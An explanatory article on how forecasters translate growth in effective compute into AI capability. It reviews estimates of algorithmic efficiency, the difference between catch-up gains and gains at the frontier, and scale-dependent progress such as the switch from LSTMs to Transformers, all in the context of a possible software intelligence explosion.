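# Translating orders of magnitude of effective compute into capability beyond human experts

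## What effective compute is and why it needs translating

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence that combines better hardware and better software on one scale. Forecasters use it to state how far AI might advance once AI systems take over the research that human scientists and engineers do today. In a typical forecast, an AI company automates its research, and within a year or so effective compute rises a million-fold through better software alone. We can't tell from that factor alone what the resulting systems could do or how many there would be. They might be a little better than the best human scientists, or so far ahead that comparing them with humans is no longer useful, and there might be thousands of them or billions. Someone has to convert the factor into capabilities and numbers of systems, and reasonable people make different choices when they do.

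In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt's median guess was that effective compute would grow about a million-fold in the first year after full automation, assuming the company goes as fast as it can. Greenblatt warned that the essay was more speculative than usual, and the same caution applies to most numbers in this field.

### Compute and how developers spend it

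Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Large training runs use so many that people talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead. One OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs is a factor of a million. OOMs are logarithms, so they add when the factors multiply. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs and a tripling is 0.48, so a sixfold rise is 0.78. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOMs a year and about 10,000-fold in all. At that pace, training compute alone would take between eight and nine years to rise a million-fold.

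Developers keep buying compute because of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and researchers estimate the other constants from past training runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. Ho and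 colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a revised rule for this split published in 2022, cut the compute required for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models.

All this concerns pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning on good answers or rewarding the model for solving problems correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute during use, rather than from larger models alone. Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers compare the results of these methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

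### Hardware multiplied by software

Software progress, in this context, means reaching the same performance with less compute, thanks to better algorithms, data or training methods. Effective compute restates the saving as an imaginary increase in hardware. Greenblatt takes the definition from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the web summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues. It is "the equivalent increase in scale" that a developer would require "to match a given model performance absent innovation". As a formula:

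effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is always relative to the methods of some reference year.

Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10^25 FLOP. This year it has three times the hardware, so it trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its researchers have found methods that need only a quarter of the compute for any given level of performance. With last year's methods, matching the new model would take four times as much compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company's effective compute has therefore risen twelvefold, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, of which hardware contributed 0.48 and software 0.60. If software alone had raised effective compute a million-fold, the company would still use 10^25 FLOP, but matching its new model with the old methods would take 10^31.

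Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, explains the idea with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The old methods form a rising line, and an innovation shifts that line to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the efficiency gain, and the vertical distance is the extra capability that the same amount of compute now produces.

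As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) spells out, multiplying efficiency by training compute assumes that the two affect capability only through their product, so that doubling either one has the same effect. This holds if software progress is scale-free, meaning that a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. The two lines in Ho's graph are then parallel. If they are not, the efficiency gain varies with the amount of training compute, and a forecaster who quotes a gain should also give the amount at which it applies.

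### Why forecasters like the measure

The main advantage of effective compute is that it combines very different kinds of progress into one growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, multiplies three factors. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on chips about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about three times. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. (In OOMs, the sum is 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48, a little over one.) The report notes that each factor is uncertain, that the uncertainties compound, and that its total is towards the low end of public estimates.

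Effective compute is also a convenient unit for forecasting automated research. Forecasters usually start by asking how much faster AI systems would find better algorithms than human researchers did in the past. Past algorithmic progress is already measured in compute saved, so, as Redwood Research points out, the answer comes almost directly in effective compute. Forecasters can then compare it with the long record of what developers gained from buying more hardware alone.

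### Why it is not a capability

Genewein and colleagues split the question of future AI into how much compute there will be and how that compute will turn into capabilities, and they regard the second part as the hard one. A forecast of million-fold growth in effective compute is consistent with either linear or exponential progress in capability. If effective compute grows exponentially, capability grows only linearly when each equal step requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, but exponentially when capability rises in proportion to effective compute.

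Even where scaling laws hold, they don't translate compute into capability. Suppose both exponents in the formula above equal 0.3. A compute-optimal developer with a million times the compute would then use a thousand times the parameters and a thousand times the data, and the removable part of the loss would fall to about an eighth. This precisely predicts how much better the model gets at guessing the next word, but not whether it can now design a better chip or run a research project.

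The definition refers to "a given model performance" without specifying the task, so the measured gain in effective compute depends on the metric. Suppose a new training method matches the old one at predicting text with half the compute, and matches its score on a mathematics benchmark with a tenth. Effective compute has doubled by the first metric and grown tenfold by the second, and both figures are valid. After six such improvements in a row, the gain for the same models is 64-fold by the first metric and a million-fold by the second.

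Anyone who reports a figure for effective compute has chosen a metric, whether or not they mention it. Ho and colleagues used text-prediction loss on two old collections of text, one of them from Wikipedia. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also used loss, on a dataset called OpenWebText. Loss has the advantage of a long, continuous record, but it leaves out most of what post-training adds. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training and data selection among the reasons pre-training compute is a weak guide to a finished system's performance.

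Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, but most have a ceiling. A test on which models already score near 100% can hardly register six more OOMs of progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that on any bounded metric, models eventually converge in performance even when the gap in compute spending between their developers grows exponentially, while on some unbounded metrics the bigger spender's lead keeps growing. The paper also notes that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring that the size of the gaps between scores mean anything.

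Efficiency can improve even when the best systems do not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% can be reached more efficiently every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Distillation can have a similar effect. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, at about 3% of the training compute. This would usually be counted as a gain of about 33 times, or 1.5 OOMs, but that count omits the compute used to train the larger model, and the small model could not do anything the larger one couldn't. If a developer's largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets the developer reach that level of capability again with less compute, but does not help it train a better model with another 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters who include such gains when estimating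 the effective compute of the strongest systems will overestimate it.

One partial remedy is to use a broader metric and display it openly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combines many benchmarks into a single score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced effective compute with the ECI as the default display in its model, partly because effective compute cannot be defined without a capability metric. The ECI still needs translating, since in that model it is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. A reader who is told that a system has gained ninety points understands its capabilities little better than one who is told it has gained six OOMs.

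### Where the conversion starts

A software intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while hardware stays roughly fixed. The *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of fast AI development, describes it as vast improvement over months to years, mainly through more efficient use of compute. AI systems do research that yields better software, which makes them smarter or cheaper to run in large numbers, so they can do more and better research. In the usual models, this loop speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and dies out if it less than doubles it.

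Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. Ho, who leans towards thinking a compute shortage would hold the loop back, puts the chance of five OOMs of software progress in a year at about 15%. Translating a gain into capability doesn't depend on who is right, because it starts from a gain of a given size.

Translating effective compute into capability requires a starting point. The usual one is full automation of AI R&D, meaning that AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Redwood Research proposes a test for this: whether progress would slow by less than 5% if all but five or ten of the humans were removed, after a short time for adjustment. The definition keeps a few people because removing everyone might expose some small task that nobody had bothered to automate, which would delay the milestone for a trivial reason. By this stage the systems are already about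 as good at AI research as the best humans. The million-fold gain comes on top of that, so the same gain applied to today's models would produce different capabilities.

From there the conversion goes through these steps:

1. Find out what the efficiency figure measured: which metric, which stages of training, and at what scale.
2. Decide whether a gain of that kind makes the strongest systems stronger, or only makes existing abilities cheaper.
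3. Convert the gain into years of progress at a recent, stated rate.
4. Compare it with the differences between past generations of models.
5. Divide it among more copies, faster copies and better ones.
6. Express the "better" part in terms of the spread of skill among human professionals.
7. Place the result on a ladder of milestones above the best human researcher.
8. Check the estimate against fields, such as board games, in which AI has already passed the experts.
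9. Estimate what the extra skill would accomplish, given that some problems reward it far more than others.
10. Run the whole calculation with ranges in place of single numbers.

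## Find out what the efficiency figure measured

Published estimates of how fast AI software improves run from about threefold a year to about sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes both ends as one range. Over two years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to ninefold and a sixtyfold gain to 3,600-fold, so a forecaster who picks the wrong end is off by a factor of 400. Some of the spread is measurement error, but a lot of it comes from researchers measuring different things, such as the compute used to train a model or the price a customer pays for an answer.

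### The cheapest way to reach a fixed level

The oldest method is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it. OpenAI did this in 2020 with AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test called ImageNet. OpenAI's researchers worked out how much training compute later networks, mostly from public re-implementations, needed to match that score. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, ShuffleNet (2017) 21 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. A 44-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year.

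Efficiency improved much faster on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the transformer, the design now used in nearly all language models, beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. OpenAI also retrained its Dota 2 video game player three months after the original and surpassed it with a fifth of the compute, a pace that would give a 625-fold gain over a year. The first system to reach a new level is often wasteful because its builders mainly wanted to reach that level, so gains measured from that system include the easy savings.

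As OpenAI pointed out, the method also doesn't measure the contribution of AlexNet itself, although the ideas behind AlexNet may have turned an impossible task into one that only needed a lot of compute.

### Fitting an equation to many models

Ho and colleagues wanted a rate for language models, but they had few cases in which a later model with known training compute matched an earlier one. They used a regression instead. They took the scaling law from the previous section and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of text D with "effective" versions that grow with the publication date Y:

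N_eff = N × e^(r(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(s(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and r and s are the yearly rates of improvement. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model with the same N and D, the regression attributes the difference to four years of better methods. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate r + s. In the best fit to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the required compute halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to three.

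The figure covers only pre-training. It also combines gains from better algorithms with gains from better training text, because the regression cannot separate them. As a rough check, the researchers tracked the compute needed to match particular older models. With the same data and method, they found that it halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another 2019 language model. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 4.1 a year on the first measure and 1.7 on the second.

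Another weakness is the assumption that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that this is false and reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for it could reduce the growth rate in one of Ho's papers by a factor of up to nine. If the early data came mostly from weak developers and the later data mostly from strong ones, the regression would show progress even if no developer had improved. Differences between developers are large enough to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) puts the efficiency gain shared by all developers at 7.5-fold in total, while the compute developers needed for the same capability varied by up to 61-fold.

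### Newer models and broader benchmarks

Later estimates use benchmark scores instead of text prediction, so they capture at least some of the effect of post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. It models capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is the number of points a model gains from each tenfold increase in compute and b is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k from families of models and tracked how b rose over time.

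The answer depends heavily on k. Suppose models with the same training compute gain eight points in a year. If k is ten points per OOM, better software was worth 0.8 OOMs, or about six times more compute. If k is six, the same gain was worth 1.33 OOMs, or about 21 times more. Estimates from the real data also vary widely. A different statistical fit in the same study gave 20 times a year, and savings calculated directly from pairs of models ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of ten.

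Aaron Scher used the direct method with more models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and a published index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, Scher found the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most.

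One critic objected that the result was driven by two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so they were easy to improve on. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but still doubted the method, with some reason, since the lines for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which works out to an annual gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold. When the data include values this extreme, the median is much safer than any average.

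The estimate may also be too high for reasons that more data wouldn't fix. Developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training text. Newer models "reason" at length before they answer, which raises their scores but uses compute that isn't counted as training compute.

### Training, running and paying

Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to produce a model, while inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run it after training. A change can improve one and worsen the other. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. A developer who halves N and quadruples D therefore uses twice the training compute, but each word from the smaller model takes about half as much compute to produce.

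Price is a third quantity and the easiest to observe. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked up the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

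The cost of achieving a given score also fell more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when the score was first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early drop came from shrinking profit margins rather than better software.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove such effects. Before any correction, the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers then kept only open models, which many firms can compete to host, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a fall of about threefold a year. Correcting for hardware alone would not bring Roodman and Bye's 13 down to three, because a factor of 6.5 would remain even if compute per dollar doubled every year.

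| Source | What became cheaper | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given text-prediction loss | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64, after a later update of the data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given score on combined benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Training compute for a given score on a benchmark index | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around Scher's overall guess of 20 |
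| *The Price of Progress* | Running an open model at a given score, hardware excluded | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a given score, hardware and margins included | 13 | 4.7 to 75, depending on the age of the score |

The row a forecaster needs depends on the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, wanted to know how many AI researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on inference efficiency. The threefold figure from open-model prices fits that purpose best, but it is based on few models and a short period, so Tadepalli pooled it with three training-based estimates and got about 2.5 times a year. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, more than learning all the other inputs together.

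### Similar numbers with different causes

Three of the best-known figures agree closely. Ho and colleagues have compute halving about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months. The open-model prices imply seven and a half. Steve Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, argues that the agreement is a coincidence. (LLM stands for large language model. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who admits to having no experience of training one.)

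Byrnes sorts progress into five kinds:

- improvements to the learning algorithm itself
- techniques that let a model handle long documents
- engineering that gets more out of particular hardware
- better data, including distillation
- changes such as reasoning that don't translate neatly into efficiency

On this account, the pre-training figure mostly reflects the switch to the transformer, a single invention whose advantage grows as models get larger. Amodei's figure probably includes a lot of hardware engineering, whose gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, then buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers get it back to 60%. They could call that a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% when they were bought has already included that gain.

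Byrnes thinks the price figure comes mostly from distillation. As large models improve, the small models distilled from them reach scores that used to require a large model.

An efficiency figure depends heavily on which savings it includes, as the falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows. OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent program for training language models, can now produce a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Over seven years, the full saving averages 2.5-fold a year. Without the hardware it averages 1.9-fold, and the learning algorithms alone average less than 1.3-fold.

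Several readers disagreed with parts of this. One thought that distillation could only help once, because after every small model has a large teacher, small models should improve exactly as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which a developer distils an older teacher into 100 billion parameters and a newer, better teacher into 40 billion. The two students might score the same, but the second would be much cheaper to run. The reader largely accepted that running costs can keep falling this way, though they can do so only while the large models keep improving.

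Another reader listed 15 techniques used in recent models but not tested in Byrnes's main source, the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). One of the study's researchers replied that it deliberately stopped in 2023. Byrnes raised the estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer, from 3–5× to about 10×. A third reader defended the regression, arguing that it should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That is right in principle, but newer models in the data also tend to be bigger, so the regression has trouble separating the effect of a model's date from that of its size.

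### How much of it is better data

Ho's view has moved somewhat towards Byrnes's. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess for software progress in training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho adds that this guess might change from one day to the next. Any such estimate requires a model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its ability. The datasets stay small because developers often keep the compute secret and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years.

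A tenfold gain each year would also make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doesn't think that their designs differ by nearly enough to explain this. Better data could explain much of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, much of it written by other models for the tasks developers care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, and Ho isn't convinced that better data accounts for the rest of the gain.

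Better data still counts as software progress under the usual definition. How the data is improved matters to a forecast of automated research, because AI systems could filter text or write practice problems themselves, while a company that relies on human experts for data has to wait for them and pay them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Public figures on post-training compute are so scarce that nobody can fit a reliable trend to them. Researchers instead estimate the value of one method at a time as a compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. In August 2025 Epoch AI did this for reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1. The calculation goes as follows:

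1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of earlier GPT models and fit an S-shaped curve through them.
2. Take the score of o1 and read off the curve how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to reach it.
3. Divide by the training compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model that o1 probably grew out of.

The answer was about nine on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about ten. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

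But part of the gain comes from running the model for longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking. The two contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain means roughly threefold from each. Thinking also made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text, so that half of the improvement requires extra compute for every question.

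The gain also applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. The same version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times larger on a mathematics competition than on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, reasoning models were essentially no better, and they gained little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have short answers that a computer can check, and reasoning training suits such tasks, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

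This makes it risky to multiply gains together. A forecaster might multiply threefold progress in pre-training by the tenfold gain from reasoning to get thirtyfold. That could be right for competition mathematics, but for a task that reasoning doesn't help, the gain is still only threefold. Earlier post-training methods typically have gains of 5 to 30 times each, according to a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues. If two of them fix the same weakness, using both brings little more than using one.

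### Questions to ask about any multiplier

- Which metric did the researchers use: text-prediction loss, one benchmark, many benchmarks or a price?
- In which direction did they measure? OpenAI asked how much less compute would reach AlexNet's old level. A compute-equivalent gain is how much more compute the old methods would need to reach a new one.
- At what scale of training compute does the figure hold?
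- Does it concern training a model or running it?
- Does it include post-training, and if so, does it count the extra compute that a reasoning model uses on each answer?

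## Decide whether the gain carries over to the frontier

Most efficiency figures describe how much less compute developers need to match an earlier model's capabilities. Anyone forecasting a software intelligence explosion needs to know how much better the strongest model becomes when its developer improves the software and keeps the same hardware. These two quantities can be quite different. Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI, for instance, covers only the first, which Scher calls catch-up progress.

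Researchers can measure catch-up directly. To measure progress at the frontier, they would have to know how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with a modern budget, which nobody had in 2012. Scher notes that if somebody had trained such a model, researchers today would be measuring catch-up to it. Researchers usually work around this by training a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

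Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the result is possible. It can also be slower, because if extra compute adds little to the best models, a better algorithm for those models may be equivalent to an enormous amount of extra compute.

### Measuring down and measuring up

The simplest model is the straight line from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

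C = k log F + b

C is capability in points and F is training compute in FLOP. As before, k is the gain in points from ten times more compute, and b is the quality of the software. If better software raises b without changing k, it adds the same number of points at every scale.

If the software changes k, the size of the gain depends on the scale and on the direction of measurement. Measured down, it is how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. Measured up, it is how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Take these two methods:

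old: C = 10 log F − 200

new: C = 12 log F − 244

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score | Gain measured down (OOMs) | Gain measured up (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | −4 | −0.33 | −0.4 |
| 10^22 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 68 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 10^30 | 100 | 116 | 1.33 | 1.6 |

At 10^26 FLOP, the new method scores 68 and the old method scores 60. The new method could have scored 60 with only 10^25.33 FLOP, so the gain measured down is 0.67 OOMs, or 4.6-fold. The old method would need 10^26.8 FLOP to score 68, so the gain measured up is 0.8 OOMs, or 6.3-fold. In OOMs, the gain measured up is always larger by the ratio of the slopes, here 12 to 10.

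A lab that tested the new method only on models below 10^22 FLOP would have rejected it. If a lab adopted the method and then bought ten times more hardware every year, the measured gain would grow by 0.2 OOMs a year. This would look like software progress of 1.6-fold a year, even with no further inventions.

Now suppose the old method levels off at 65 points. At 10^26 FLOP, the gain measured down is still 0.67 OOMs, because the old method's score of 60 is below that plateau. But no amount of compute would take the old method to 68, so the gain measured up has no finite value.

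### Where a decade of gains came from

The best evidence on whether real improvements change the slope is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (first released in November 2025 and since revised). They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They started with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one part of the model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Several other changes made almost no difference.

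The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard choice for language before the Transformer. The measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

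They then included published estimates for improvements they could not easily test. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3-fold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. The total came to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Scaling experiments explained most of the rest. The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to each family:

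L − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

The 1.9 is the paper's estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes 19% of the reducible loss for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at the loss level used in the ablations, 29-fold at a lower loss, and about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, based on the fitted curves. A "retro" Transformer, without most of the improvements made after 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed the slope.

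The other change that depends on scale is the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text. An earlier rule, from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put much more of any extra compute into size. The loss from that mistake grows as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from the switch, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn, though they admit this is unclear for many models.

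At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, the total works out like this:

| Change | Gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352-fold | 2.55 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 0.57 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 0.41 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 3.53 |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. Earlier versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave somewhat different numbers. The ICML 2026 abstract accounts for a 6,930-fold gain and puts the scale-dependent share at close to 90%. A summary of the first version by MIT FutureTech, the researchers' lab, gives 91% at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute frontier of 2025.

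The totals shift because they are extrapolated from experiments that stopped below 10^18 FLOP. The figures for 2023 extend the fitted curves by at least four OOMs. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. The researchers also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if developers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers.

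The published curves also show how much the gain depends on the direction of measurement. An LSTM would need roughly 1,300 times more compute to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the retro Transformer would need only about 200 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with that same budget.

How fast the efficiency advantage grows also depends on which older method is used for comparison. If each mixture-of-experts Transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold if the published estimate holds at every scale.

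Anson Ho finds the argument plausible but not decisive. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the degree of scale dependence could vary with scale. Scale dependence also can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving over a year when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains that more easily, though better data could change the slope too.

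Separate experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offer some support. They tested several improvements on small language models. The improvements the researchers had classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those classed as compute-dependent made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. This is the pattern in the first two rows of the toy example, but the experiments did not reach a scale where the compute-dependent methods were clearly ahead.

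### What changes when the hardware is fixed

In a software intelligence explosion, the developer cannot rely on growing hardware to enlarge the gains from old inventions. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which J. Tillman wrote for the research nonprofit Forethought in August 2026, estimates how much smaller the gains are without that growth. With training compute growing as it really did from 2017 to 2025, the first version of the MIT study implied a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency, or 3.5-fold a year. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

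Even the slower rate is generous, since almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Without that change, progress at fixed compute would have been very slow. But 10^18 FLOP is very little compute, and with more of it, the Transformer would have produced a far larger gain from the day it was invented.

The MIT study may also understate how much gains depend on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Tillman cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20, both growing with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the study, argued that mixture-of-experts models need several times more text per active parameter than ordinary ones, so comparisons that give both the same amount understate the gain. The commenter put the gain at about threefold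 when one in eight parts of the network is active and sixfold when one in 32 is.

Some improvements shrink with scale. Tillman cites a paper on filtering training text, which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that a developer with enough compute does best with no filtering. An automated lab that tested thousands of ideas on small models would find many such gains and lose them in its largest training run.

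One reader of the announcement argued that, without growing hardware, the remaining software gains are so small that an intelligence explosion would fizzle. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can say what a third would do. Tillman accepts both arguments. If the future resembles the past, progress at fixed compute should be slower than the published rates. But if each new scale of compute makes new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, the past is a poor guide, because a company with 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP available might find methods that nobody could have noticed at 10^22.

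This also affects how easily researchers find improvements. If a method's advantage grows with compute, even a clumsy implementation will beat a carefully tuned rival at large enough scale. One commenter in a related discussion guessed that developers typically validate new training methods within two OOMs of the final run. Another objected that, if this were strictly true, past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to much larger models, yet developers still use Transformers. An automated lab would be limited by the number of large experiments it could run.

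Davidson and Houlden corrected for fixed hardware in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. They worried that researchers had been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which would not be possible if the scale stopped growing. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which fixed performance at AlexNet's level, had found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied their estimate of r by 9/16, which cut it from 3 to about 1.7. They then lowered it to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by 2030.

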